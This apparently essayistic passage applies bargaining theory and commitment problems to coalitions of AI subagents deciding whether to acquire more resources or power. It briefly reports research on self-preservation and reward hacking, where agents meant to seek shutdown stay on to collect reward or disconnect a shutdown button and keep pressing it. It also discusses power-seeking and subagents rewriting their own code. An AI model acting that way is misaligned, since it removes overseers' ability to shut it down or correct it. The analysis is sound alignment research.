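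David Thorstad objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this tells us little about the goals an agent is likely to have. He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street or rob. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one.

If he could also blackmail or murder her, some crime would rank highest in 18 of the 24 ways to assign his four values to the four actions. But he is no more likely to commit a crime just because there are more crimes to choose from. Similarly, Thorstad argues, an AI trained to prefer shutdown to harming people needn't be lucky to have that preference.

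Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems have random goals either, and allows that they might predictably have values that make them uninterested in power. Some designers are trying to produce such goals, for example in proposals for shutdown-seeking and low-impact agents.

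But designers may not get the goals they intend. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that is supposed to seek shutdown but also comes to value the steps towards it. It may then stay on indefinitely to keep collecting the reward for those steps. Goldstein and Robinson describe an AI that learns to care about pressing its shutdown button instead of about shutting down, which gives it a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing. In both cases, a member meant to seek shutdown would have a reason to help the coalition survive.

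To learn how common these goals are, we would therefore need evidence about which goals particular training methods produce. We can't learn this by counting goals or asking what designers want. Even if these goals are rare, a large coalition may well include a member with one. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance of objecting to an acquisition, the chance of at least one objector is about 10 percent in a coalition of 10 and 63 percent in a coalition of 100.

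Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, we should think it as likely to be drawn to power for its own sake as to be averse to it. Agents might still lean towards power because it is also useful. This is a reasonable way to predict one agent's choice, but it is less helpful for a coalition whose members have vetoes, because a member that loves power can't cancel out the veto of one that hates it.

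### What one objector can do

Suppose acquiring more servers would raise the utility of nine members by 2 each and lower the austere member's by 5. Under the unanimity rule, the austere member blocks the servers. If the coalition instead maximises the sum of its members' utilities, it accepts them, because the total rises by 13. If the sum is weighted, the coalition rejects the servers only when the austere member has more than 3.6 times the weight of each other member.

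When the coalition maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, an objector can still reduce how much it acquires. Suppose each extra server lowers the austere member's utility by one unit, while the other members' combined gain shrinks with each server. With equal weights, the coalition stops when the next server would give the others less than one unit. Without the austere member, it would continue as long as an extra server benefited them at all.

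The coalition may also be able to win over the austere member, which objects equally to every machine, while the others value some machines more than others. If the coalition accepts 20 servers and scraps 20 broken printers, the austere member is no worse off and the others have the servers. If there are no printers to scrap, the austere member might still agree in exchange for something else it values, such as a larger garden, if that makes up for the extra machines.

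Such a deal is impossible if the austere member cares only about the number of machines and the others care only about having more of them, as with the two members fighting over the thermostat. It is also impossible if nothing could make up for breaking the austere member's vow. If the loss is finite, a deal is possible when the others can make up for it with something the austere member values and still keep some of their gain. There may be many deals that every member would accept, ranging from those that barely make up for the austere member's loss to those that give it most of the benefit.

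## Does a fair bargaining rule give every member a share of growth?

A coalition that could make many deals needs a way to choose one. Economists have studied this problem since 1950, when the mathematician John Nash proposed a standard way to describe a negotiation. His description has two parts, as Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. The feasible set, S, contains every combination of utilities the members could reach by agreement. The disagreement point, d, gives each member's utility if they fail to agree. An agreement needs everyone's consent, so any member can bring about d by refusing.

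For a coalition, S is the jointly attainable set. The standard theory assumes that members can choose by lottery, that some agreement would give everyone more than d, and that they can always throw utility away. A bargaining rule picks one combination from S. Four rules are especially common:

- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the members' utilities, u₁ + … + uₙ.
- The Nash rule maximises the product of their gains, (u₁ − d₁) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).
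- The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule uses each member's aspiration, aᵢ, which is the most it could get while the others still get at least their disagreement utilities. The rule picks the highest point at which (uᵢ − dᵢ)/(aᵢ − dᵢ) is the same for every member.
- The egalitarian rule picks the highest point at which uᵢ − dᵢ is the same for every member.

### A gift that one member would refuse

Suppose two members, Alice and Bob, share a server. Each of Alice's tasks needs 1 unit of memory (RAM) and 2 units of processing power (CPU), while each of Bob's needs 2 RAM and 1 CPU. A member's utility is the number of its tasks that the server runs, counting fractions, and if they can't agree, the server runs nothing. With 12 units of each resource, they can run a of Alice's tasks and b of Bob's as long as

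a + 2b ≤ 12 (RAM) and 2a + b ≤ 12 (CPU).

All four rules choose (4, 4), which uses everything. Now someone offers them 12 more units of CPU for free.

| Rule | 12 RAM and 12 CPU | 12 RAM and 24 CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (4, 4) | (12, 0) |
| Nash | (4, 4) | (6, 3) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (4, 4) | (6, 3) |
| Egalitarian | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

With 24 CPU, only RAM limits how many tasks Alice and Bob can run, and each of Bob's tasks uses as much RAM as two of Alice's. The utilitarian rule therefore runs only Alice's tasks. The Nash rule selects (6, 3) over (4, 4) because 6 × 3 is 18 and 4 × 4 is 16. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, Alice's aspiration is now 12 and Bob's is 6, and each gets half of their aspiration.

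The server can still run every combination of tasks it could run before. Bob's individually attainable utility is still 6, and Alice's has doubled. But Bob should veto the gift under three of the four rules, because he knows how the coalition will use it. Under the egalitarian rule, Bob has no reason to object to the gift and Alice has no reason to want it.

Better software could cause the same dispute. If Alice found a way to run each task with half a unit of CPU instead of two, the original server would have the same feasible set as the one with 24 CPU, so Bob would have a reason to oppose her discovery.

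### Agents that bargain internally

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agency, has proposed that a single agent could weigh its conflicting goals in much the same way as the Nash rule. He calls this geometric rationality. Each subagent i has a weight pᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The agent chooses the policy with the highest weighted geometric mean of its subagents' expected utilities:

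E[u₁]^p₁ × … × E[uₙ]^pₙ.

With equal weights, this is the Nash rule with every member's disagreement utility set to zero, an assumption that *unpacking geometric rationality* makes explicit.

Garrabrant imagines that two-thirds of you wants to save the world and one-third wants to play video games. If you maximised a weighted sum of the hours spent on each, you would never play. Maximising the geometric mean with the same weights would give a third of your time to games.

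A geometrically rational agent can also prefer a lottery to every one of its prizes. If the pizza committee must choose between pepperoni and mushroom, either pizza leaves one member with nothing, so the product of the members' utilities is zero. A coin toss gives each member an expected utility of one half, so the product is a quarter. An agent that maximises the expected value of a single utility function would never strictly prefer the toss to both pizzas.

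Garrabrant accepts that this means giving up independence, so mixing in a third option can reverse a preference. In his example, a married couple is choosing where to live. Suppose the wife's utilities for Atlanta, Boston and California are 3, 2 and 2, and the husband's are 1, 4 and 10. Between Atlanta and Boston, they choose Boston, because 2 × 4 is more than 3 × 1. Now suppose he has an 80 percent chance of getting a job in California, and they have to plan for the case where he doesn't. Falling back on Atlanta gives them expected utilities of 2.2 and 8.2, with a product of about 18.0. Falling back on Boston gives 2 and 8.8, with a product of 17.6. They plan on Atlanta, because he already expects so much utility from California.

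In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo draws on Garrabrant's work and treats an agent's goals as self-interested subagents that bargain over how those goals will change. One subagent's goal is to make the others more systematic. Outside incentives can strengthen or weaken a subagent's position, but they don't determine the outcome. A simple subagent that secured its influence early enough may keep it as others grow more capable. Ngo leaves open which bargaining rule fits such an agent and what would make its internal agreements binding.

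He expects growth to make these bargains easier. He says he can easily fulfil the wishes of his younger selves because he is smarter than they were and has many more resources. This seems right for subagents that want a fixed amount, like the gardener. It is less convincing for a member like Bob, who always wants to run more tasks. If Bob and Alice were equally weighted parts of a geometrically rational agent, the agent would run fewer of Bob's tasks after it received the extra CPU.

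Giving Bob twice Alice's weight would let him keep his 4 tasks when the CPU arrived, but it would not solve the problem in general. If the gift were 12 units of RAM instead, the same weights would give (2, 8), and Alice would object.

### What the monotonicity axioms guarantee

Nash derived his rule from four conditions, or axioms. The outcome must be Pareto optimal, meaning that no Pareto improvement is possible. If the members' positions are symmetric, they must get equal utilities. Rescaling a member's utility must not change the real outcome. And removing options the members didn't choose must not change their choice.

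In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the last of these and showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a single rule. The two rules treat unchosen options differently. Suppose the server has 24 CPU, but its operator won't let it run more than 6 of Alice's tasks. The Nash rule still gives (6, 3), since that allocation is already within the cap. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves to (4, 4), because the cap lowers Alice's aspiration from 12 to 6, the same as Bob's.

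Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's condition on unchosen options with a form of monotonicity. Kıbrıs distinguishes three versions of monotonicity. In each, the feasible set grows from S to a set T that contains S, while the disagreement point stays the same.

- Individual monotonicity: if every member except i has the same aspiration in S and T, then i gets at least as much from T as from S.
- Restricted monotonicity: if every member has the same aspiration in S and T, then no member gets less from T than from S.
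- Strong monotonicity: no member gets less from T than from S, whatever happens to the aspirations.

Kalai and Smorodinsky used the axiom of individual monotonicity. The extra CPU raises Alice's aspiration but leaves Bob's at 6, so the axiom protects Alice, whose tasks rise from 4 to 6, but not Bob.

The Nash rule doesn't satisfy even restricted monotonicity. Suppose each of two members could get 20 units of utility if the other got nothing, and their best compromise gives them 15 each. Then a new option appears that gives the first member 20 and the second 14. Each member's aspiration is still 20. The Nash rule selects the new option because it raises the product of their utilities from 225 to 280. The utilitarian rule selects it too, so the second member loses a unit under both rules. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules instead select a lottery between the new option and the second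 member's favourite outcome, which gives each member an expected utility of about 15.4.

| Rule | Rescaling changes nothing | Restricted monotonicity | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No | No | No | No |
| Nash | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When growth lowers the smallest utility in a two-member coalition under the Nash rule, it always raises the total. On the server, the smaller number of tasks falls from 4 to 3, but the total rises from 8 to 9. *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* proves this result for the Nash rule and a family of similar rules, and proves that it can fail with three or more members. Suppose three members can get (10, 10, 40), and then (9, 18, 30) becomes available too. The Nash rule switches to the new option,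 which lowers both the smallest utility and the total.

### Why equal gains protect everyone

In 1977 Kalai proved that the egalitarian rule is the only strongly monotonic rule that treats symmetric members equally, never picks an outcome if another would make everyone better off, and isn't affected by adding a constant to a member's utilities.

*Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program* (Vartiainen, 2012) gives a short proof, which the server illustrates well. The proof starts with a smaller problem, in which each member can have anything up to 4 tasks. The members' positions are symmetric, so the rule must choose (4, 4). All of these options are also available on the server with 24 CPU, so by strong monotonicity neither member can get fewer than 4 tasks there. But with 12 RAM, (4, 4) is the only way to give both members at least 4, so the rule must choose it. The same argument works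 for other feasible sets, starting from a square whose corner is the highest point at which both members get the same amount.

Dropping the symmetry requirement also allows proportional rules, which keep the members' gains in a fixed ratio. Suppose Alice gets two tasks for each of Bob's. With 12 CPU the outcome is (4.8, 2.4), and with 24 it is (6, 3). Bob would veto (6, 3) under the Nash rule, but here he gains from the extra CPU because he started with less. Dictatorship is also strongly monotonic, as Kıbrıs notes. If Alice were a dictator, the extra CPU would raise her from 6 tasks to 12, and Bob would still get none.

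The result extends from bargaining in which everyone must agree or get nothing to games in which smaller groups can cooperate without the rest. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) found that, given some other weak axioms, only a generalised family of egalitarian rules is monotonic in these games.

The egalitarian rule requires a common scale for the members' utilities. If we counted each of Alice's tasks as two units of utility, the rule would give her 2.4 tasks and Bob 4.8 on the original server. Vartiainen thinks this dependence on a common scale makes the rule hard to justify as a description of how people bargain, and concludes that strong monotonicity is too strong a requirement. The objection matters for a coalition of subagents because their preferences don't determine a common scale.

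Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, suggest a way to choose one. If each member can imagine the best outcome that any technology could give it, we can set its utility for that outcome to 1. This could work for the gardener, whose goal the coalition can fully achieve. But the prime searcher always wants more computing power, so it has no best outcome.

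### Dividing the goods themselves

The theorems about S and d deal only with utilities. A rule that also depends on the goods could start by giving each member half of everything. On the original server, half of each resource is enough for each member to run 3 tasks. With 24 CPU, Alice's half is enough for 6 tasks and Bob's is still enough for 3, so neither loses from the gift under a strict equal split. Bob objects under the Nash rule because he was running 4 tasks before the gift. He could run more than 3 because the members use the resources in different proportions.

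Researchers who study fair division call a rule resource monotonic if no member loses when there is more to divide. Moulin and Thomson (1988) proved in *Can everyone benefit from growth?* that no rule can always meet this condition, be Pareto optimal, and give each member at least as much utility as an equal share would.

The server example is enough to show the conflict. With 24 CPU, an equal share guarantees Alice 6 tasks and Bob 3, and (6, 3) is the only feasible outcome that gives them both that much. If the server instead had 24 RAM and 12 CPU, the same reasoning would require (3, 6). Since neither the extra CPU nor the extra RAM may make anyone worse off, Alice and Bob can each have had at most 3 tasks on the original server. But 3 each isn't Pareto optimal, because they could have had 4 each.

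Moulin and Thomson also proved that any rule that is both resource monotonic and Pareto optimal must sometimes give one person more of every good than another. The egalitarian rule does this when one member is harder to satisfy. If each of Bob's tasks needed twice as much RAM and CPU as each of Alice's, he would need twice as much of both to run as many tasks as she does.

Chen and Maskin reached a similar conclusion for two people who divide goods and use them in private production. They required that neither person lose when technology improves, that people with identical utility functions get equal utilities, and that the outcome be Pareto optimal. Only the egalitarian rule meets all three conditions. They pointed out that people who would lose from someone else's better technology might try to sabotage it.

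### One good, several goods and indivisible goods

Chun and Thomson (1988), in *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics*, found that when two people share a single good, neither loses from growth under the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but that one person can lose when there are two or more goods.

Diminishing returns also help the utilitarian rule share growth. If each extra unit of a single good is worth less to a member than the one before, the rule can give each new unit to whoever gains most from it without taking any from the others. Suppose instead that the prime searcher gets 2 units of utility from each unit of compute, but the forecaster gets x²/4 from x units, because its forecasts improve faster as its model grows. With 6 units of compute, the utilitarian rule gives everything to the prime searcher, because that produces 12 units of utility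 and giving everything to the forecaster would produce 9. With 10 units, it gives everything to the forecaster, because that produces 25 and the prime searcher would produce only 20. The prime searcher would want to keep the coalition small, since this growth would cut its utility from 12 to 0.

An equal split satisfies all of Chen and Maskin's conditions if there is one good and returns never increase. With increasing returns, it may not be Pareto optimal. For example, if there is one machine and each member needs all of it to get anything done, they do better by tossing a coin for it than by splitting it.

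With several goods, whether every member gains from growth depends partly on whether the goods can replace one another. RAM and CPU can't in the server example, which is why extra CPU makes the fixed supply of RAM more valuable to Alice. Suppose instead that Alice gets 1 unit of utility from each unit of RAM and 2 from each unit of CPU, while Bob gets 2 from RAM and 1 from CPU. With 12 units of each good, the Nash rule gives her all the CPU and him all the RAM, for utilities of 24 each. With 12 more CPU, she gets 48 and he still gets 24. If they then received another 12 CPU, they would split it equally and both would gain.

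Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, use resource monotonicity to argue for a market rule for goods like these. Everyone gets the same budget and buys goods at prices that balance supply and demand, which gives the same utilities as the Nash rule. But Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2018), in *Monotonicity and competitive equilibrium in cake-cutting*, found that common ways of dividing a varied resource, such as land, can leave someone worse off when there is more of it, even if it is easy to divide.

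Even the egalitarian rule can work poorly when goods are indivisible. Suppose the forecaster can use a single graphics card, but the prime searcher needs two at once. If the coalition has one card, strict equality means leaving it idle, since the prime searcher can't gain anything from it. It seems better to let the forecaster use it all the time. But if a second card arrives and the members take turns using the pair, the forecaster can work only half the time, so it would have been better off if the coalition had refused the second card.

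If each member's utility is the sum of the values of its items, the members can avoid such losses by taking turns to pick items. An extra item then never makes any member worse off, but two members may end up with items they would both prefer to trade.

### Guaranteeing each member what it already has

The others could win Bob's vote by promising that he will never run fewer than 4 tasks, assuming they would keep the promise. His 4 tasks use 8 of the 12 units of RAM, which leaves enough for 4 of Alice's. The guarantee fully protects Bob, but the new CPU sits idle and Alice gains nothing from it.

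A guarantee leaves something to share only if the old outcome is no longer Pareto optimal. On the server, this requires more RAM. Suppose the gift were 12 CPU and 3 RAM. The table shows what each rule gives the members with and without a guarantee of 4 tasks each. With the guarantee, they bargain as if (4, 4) were the disagreement point.

| Rule | No guarantee | Guarantee of (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
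| Utilitarian | (11, 2) | (7, 4) |
| Nash | (7.5, 3.75) | (5.5, 4.75) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6.67, 4.17) | (5.5, 4.75) |
| Egalitarian | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |

Bob would still lose under the utilitarian and Nash rules if he had no guarantee, even though the coalition now has enough to make both members better off. With the guarantee, neither member loses, and both gain under every rule except the utilitarian one.

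The guarantee makes no difference under the egalitarian rule. Kalai had required this as an axiom, which Rachmilevitch (2012) calls "step-by-step negotiations" in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*. If members first settle a smaller problem and then use its outcome as the disagreement point for a larger one, they must end up where they would have by bargaining over the larger problem from the start. Proportional rules satisfy this axiom, but the Nash rule doesn't. Under the Nash rule, Alice would therefore rather bargain afresh once the hardware arrives, while Bob would rather build on the old agreement.

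Even a gift of CPU alone can leave something to share if the coalition can trade it. Suppose the coalition can swap 3 units of CPU for 1 unit of RAM. It could keep 3 of the 12 new units and swap the other 9 for 3 units of RAM. The server would then have 15 units of CPU and 15 of RAM, enough for each member to run 5 tasks.

The members could also pay each other. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes two people bargaining over tokens that one values much more. If they consider only splitting the tokens, they miss a better deal, in which that person takes all the tokens and pays the other. Similarly, if every task earns its owner a dollar and both members care only about money, Alice could use the whole server with 24 CPU, earn $12 and pay Bob $6. Each would have made only $4 before the gift. But if Bob cares only about how many of his tasks the server runs, and money can't buy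 more RAM, Alice has nothing to offer him.

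## Can members agree to expand before they have settled who gets what?

A promise to share the gains from growth is worth little to a member who doubts that the others will keep it. Suppose members A and B have 10 units of compute a month and split them equally, because neither can run anything without the other. Someone offers to replace their machines with new ones that provide 15 units. Only A can operate the new machines, and A could run half of them without B. If the members bargain again after the swap, A can get 7.5 units without B's agreement, while B can get none without A's. Splitting the other 7.5 equally gives A 11.25 units and B 3.75, which is less than the 5 B had before.

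B has 5 units now, so B vetoes the swap. Yet any binding promise to give B more than 5 but less than 10 units would leave both members better off. If A promised 7, for example, A would keep 8. The only obstacle is that A can't make the promise binding. A veto over the later division wouldn't protect B either, because using it would leave B with nothing.

A could try to compensate B in advance. If the new machines start next month, the most A can give B this month is A's own 5 units. B will lose 1.25 units in every later month, so 5 units cover four months of losses. If the machines last longer than that, and B cares about later months as much as this one, A can't give B enough.

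### Paying for growth that others will share

Economists call a related difficulty the hold-up problem. One party has to make an investment, but the others will later take so much of the return that investing isn't worthwhile for that party. Suppose the weather forecaster can spend 3 units writing software that will give the coalition 5 more. If the members then split the 5 equally, the forecaster gets 2.5 and is half a unit worse off. It therefore doesn't write the software, and the coalition misses a net gain of 2 units. A binding promise to refund one of the forecaster's 3 units would make the work worthwhile for it.

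The political scientist Robert Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, uses a two-period model to separate this problem from B's. Whoever holds power in the first period decides whether to invest, and whoever holds power in the second takes everything. Investing costs a fraction k of the first period's total and makes the second period's total larger by a fraction r. The investor's chance of still holding power is p if it doesn't invest and q if it does. It gains from investing when

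k < q(1 + r) − p.

If investing has no effect on power, then q = p and the condition becomes k < pr. The investment is worthwhile for the two sides together whenever k < r, so the investor will turn down some good investments, which is known as the hold-up problem. For example, it won't spend 20 percent of the total to make the next total 50 percent larger if it has only a 30 percent chance of benefiting.

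If investing weakens the investor, q is less than p, and the investor may refuse even when the investment is free. B has the same problem with shares instead of chances, because a quarter of 15 is less than half of 10.

When investing strengthens the investor, Powell's model predicts too much growth. Suppose a member can spend 2 units to raise the next total from 10 to 11, and doing so also raises its chance of control from 50 to 70 percent. Its expected amount rises from 5 units to 7.7, which is more than the 2 it spends, so it invests even though the coalition as a whole spends 2 units to gain 1. In Powell's model the investor decides alone. In a coalition with vetoes, the other member would refuse, because its own expected amount would fall from 5 to 3.3.

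### Fighting before the balance shifts

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so it is puzzling that they ever fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. They may still be unable to reach it because each has a reason to break it. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is betrayed first will be dead and unable to retaliate.

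A change in strength can have the same effect even when nobody can win by surprise. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) restates a model of Fearon's in which two states divide a benefit every year. Suppose the benefit is worth 1 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. State 1 would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 percent chance from next year on.

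If state 2 fights now, it expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year. If it waits, state 1 will be able to get 0.56 a year by fighting and won't accept less, which leaves at most 0.44 for state 2. State 1 would promise 0.6 a year to state 2, since keeping 0.4 is better than the 0.24 it expects from a war now, but next year it will want to break that promise. State 1 can give state 2 all of this year's benefit, but to a patient state one good year is worth much less than a permanent loss, so state 2 attacks.

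If the states are patient enough, war follows whenever

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. Here the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.2. If state 1's chance were going to rise only to 50 percent, the left side would be 0.16 and the states could stay at peace. Powell finds the same pattern in wars over territory that itself confers strength, such as a mountain pass. Bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the surplus the two sides would save by agreeing.

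He also considers a state made up of two factions, which is closer to a coalition. Suppose a settlement would give the state 84 percent of a disputed territory, while a war would give it 64 percent on average. Whichever faction is in power gets 80 percent of what the state has. The current ruling faction has an even chance of staying in power after a settlement, and a 90 percent chance after a victory. It therefore expects 42 percent of the territory from settling and about 47 percent from fighting, so it chooses a war that is bad for the state as a whole. The other faction expects 42 percent from settling and only 17 percent from fighting, and would block the war if it had a veto. So members who can't bind one another may make harmful acquisitions as well as miss good ones.

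The economist Daron Acemoglu made the general argument in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). The Coase theorem holds that if people can bargain freely and enforce their contracts, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the legal rights. A political version would predict that societies choose efficient policies whoever holds power. Acemoglu argued that this fails because the state enforces contracts, and nobody can enforce a contract against whoever controls the state. So rulers can't credibly promise to use their power well in return for payment, and their successors can't credibly promise to compensate them for giving it up.

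The laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports this argument's claim about commitment. Groups reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when only some players had these options or when using them redistributed power.

### When nobody knows who will win

B knows that it will lose from the swap. In other cases, members know roughly how many of them will gain but not which ones. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) uses this uncertainty to explain why voters reject reforms that most of them would later support. In its example, 40 percent of people work in an industry the reform will help and 60 percent in one it will hurt. A third of the second group will gain by switching industries. Each person gains or loses 0.2.

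The reform would benefit 60 percent of voters. But nobody in the threatened industry knows who will switch industries successfully, so each person there expects to lose 0.067 and votes against the reform, and together they make up 60 percent of voters. Fernandez and Rodrik think this fits the opening of trade in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where businesses were unenthusiastic beforehand and became its firmest defenders. Voters who reject a reform don't learn who would have gained from it, so they keep rejecting it, whereas they may repeal a reform they have tried. Promising to compensate the losers may not help, because once the reform is in place the winners can vote to stop paying.

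In *Resistance to Reform*, a reply with the same main title, Ciccone (2001) points out that uncertainty can also help a reform. If 40 percent of people will gain 10 each and 60 percent will lose 1 each, a majority would reject the reform if they knew who would gain and who would lose. If nobody knows, everyone expects to gain 3.4. Once the reform is adopted, some people will move into the activities that benefit from it, which gives them a reason to keep it.

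These results depend on majority voting. Under the unanimity rule, if a change would leave every member better off, each still expects to gain when nobody knows who will get which gain. So the uncertainty can't block a change that would otherwise pass, but it can allow one that would otherwise fail. Suppose an expansion will give nine members 2 units of utility each and leave the tenth 5 units worse off, like the servers that the austere member vetoed. If nobody knows who the loser will be, each expects to gain 1.3 units and they all agree. Once the loser finds out, it can't reverse the expansion if that takes everyone's consent, but if using the new resources takes everyone's consent, it can block their use until the others compensate it.

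### A contract for the pizza committee

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell are more hopeful because they think members can sign contracts that fill the gaps their vetoes leave in the group's preferences. In their shared-pizza example, mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are worth 1, 2 and 3 to Lorell, and 2, 3 and 1 to Wentworth. They start with plain cheese, which is worth nothing to either, and then receive random offers of other pizzas.

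Suppose there are two equally likely sequences of offers. In one, Lorell and Wentworth take anchovy, but Lorell vetoes a later swap to pepperoni. In the other, they take mushroom, but Wentworth vetoes a later swap to anchovy. They are equally likely to end up with anchovy or mushroom, so Lorell's expected utility is 2 and Wentworth's is 1.5.

Before any offers arrive, Lorell and Wentworth could each agree to give up one veto. Lorell would allow them to trade anchovy for pepperoni, and Wentworth would allow them to trade mushroom for anchovy. They would then end up with pepperoni half the time and anchovy half the time. Anchovy is as likely as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so each gains half a unit on average.

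This exchange is less balanced if one sequence is more common. If the sequence that starts with anchovy happens three times in four, Lorell would make his concession three times as often as Wentworth, and would lose by signing. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. As soon as they sign it, a random draw decides whether Lorell gives up his veto. If the chance that he gives it up is one in three, anchovy is again as likely as it was without the contract.

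| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Lorell's utility | Wentworth's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 0% | 75% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give up a veto | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Lorell gives his up one time in three | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

After the draw, the committee either ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, or ranks pepperoni and anchovy equally, with both above mushroom. A single utility function can represent either ranking. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works whenever the members all prefer one option to another and are deadlocked between each of these and a third. Giving up one veto makes the third option more common and giving up the other makes it rarer, so some pair of probabilities leaves its frequency unchanged. As long as such deadlocks remain, the members can gain from another contract.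 Once none remain, the coalition behaves like an ordinary utility maximiser.

A and B could use a similar contract if either of them could learn to operate the new machines. They would toss a coin for the job before the swap. Each would have an even chance of getting 11.25 units or 3.75, an average of 7.5, so both would agree. The loser would then want to cancel the swap, so the contract has to remove the loser's veto as well.

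### What the contract leaves out

Wentworth and Lorell list several gaps in their argument. One is that the committee members are inconsistently myopic, since they consider future offers when they sign the contract but ignore them when they trade. A less myopic committee might accept a mushroom pizza that neither member likes much, because vegetarians will swap a sausage pizza for it. The inconsistency makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training process chooses the members' preferences in advance. Otherwise the argument has to account for each pizza's value in later trades.

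Those values change. A mushroom pizza is worth less when little time is left to trade it, or when there are fewer vegetarians than the members expected. A contract that permanently fixes a ranking could then make the members do things none of them wants, so they may need to agree on a policy for responding to new information.

The members may also disagree about which offers are likely. If Lorell thinks the sequence that starts with anchovy is common and Wentworth thinks it is rare, there may be no probability that both find attractive, though bets or insurance might still let them agree.

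Finally, they have to choose one contract from many. In the unbalanced case, if Wentworth always gives up his veto, both gain as long as Lorell gives up his with a probability between one in six and two in three. Wentworth prefers a higher probability and Lorell a lower one. If they can't agree on a number, they keep their vetoes and the resulting losses. Wentworth and Lorell accept that this can happen.

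Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down prompted Wentworth to develop the argument. Thornley objects that a decision rule that looks further ahead avoids the loss without completing the preferences. If the committee compares whole plans before the offers arrive and rules out any plan that is worse for both members than another, it will rule out always vetoing. It can then accept pepperoni in one sequence and anchovy in the other, and still have no preference between the two toppings afterwards.

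This objection seems right for a single agent whose preferences have gaps, because following the plan never requires it to take something it likes less. The objection is weaker for a coalition, because Lorell already has the anchovy pizza when the pepperoni arrives and would rather keep it. So the coalition may not need complete preferences, but planning ahead helps only if its members can bind themselves not to veto later swaps.

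### Can subagents bind themselves?

Subagents inside one system have some advantages over people and states in making agreements. If they share a memory, they can't disagree about what they promised or whether someone kept the promise. If they can read each other's code, each can check what the other will do before it gives anything up. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, describes commitments of the form "I'll cooperate if and only if you're committed to this same strategy". With such commitments, two gunslingers who could read each other's intentions could both put down their guns. Subagents also act through a single body or set of machines, so they may be able to write an agreement directly into the procedure that chooses their actions, which would leave A no later opportunity to break its promise to B.

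But anything that can write that procedure may also be able to change it. If running the new machines gives A access to the coalition's code, the expansion B is worried about would also let A cancel B's protection. Further training could change the members' goals or influence even if none of them decides to break a promise. Being able to read the code doesn't always help, because the members of a neural network may be patterns spread across billions of numbers, and inspecting those numbers may not reveal what a member will do in a new situation. Unlike people, who can go to court, the members have no outside enforcer unless the system's designers or owners take on that role.

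B could ask for a rule that is hard to change. Powell describes evidence that political parties do this. In American states, Democrats were more likely to pass laws that restrict government agencies when they expected to lose control soon. Such rules are wasteful because they also prevent useful changes. Still, if a rigid rule used up 2 of the 15 units but guaranteed B 6, A would have 7 and both would be better off than before the swap. The rule has to be in place before the new machines arrive, and kept where A can't change it afterwards.

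Being able to commit can also make things worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before they learn that the demands are incompatible. Members who can bind themselves therefore need to be careful about what they commit to first.

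### Making disputes cheaper

Members who can't agree on a division might still agree to waste less when they disagree. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a way to do this, called a safe Pareto improvement. It changes how the members bargain so that all of them are better off whatever their original bargaining strategies were, and it doesn't require them to agree on what would be fair.

One version is a simulated conflict. The parties make the same demands as before, but if talks fail, they simulate the fight and honour the result. Another is a surrogate goal. A member has its successor care slightly more about something new than about the original goal, so that anyone who wants to threaten the successor will threaten the new thing instead. The successor makes the same concessions as before, but if someone carries out the threat, it doesn't harm the original goal.

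Suppose A and B expect to fight over the 15 units, that fighting will destroy 6 of them, and that each has an even chance of winning the rest. Each expects 4.5 units, less than it has now, so both would veto the expansion. If they can commit to a simulated fight instead, each expects 7.5 and both approve. But if A would win three times in four, the simulation raises B's expected amount only from 2.25 to 3.75, and B still prefers the 5 units it has. Simulating the conflict avoids the waste but leaves each side's bargaining power unchanged, so a much weaker side can still have reason to veto.

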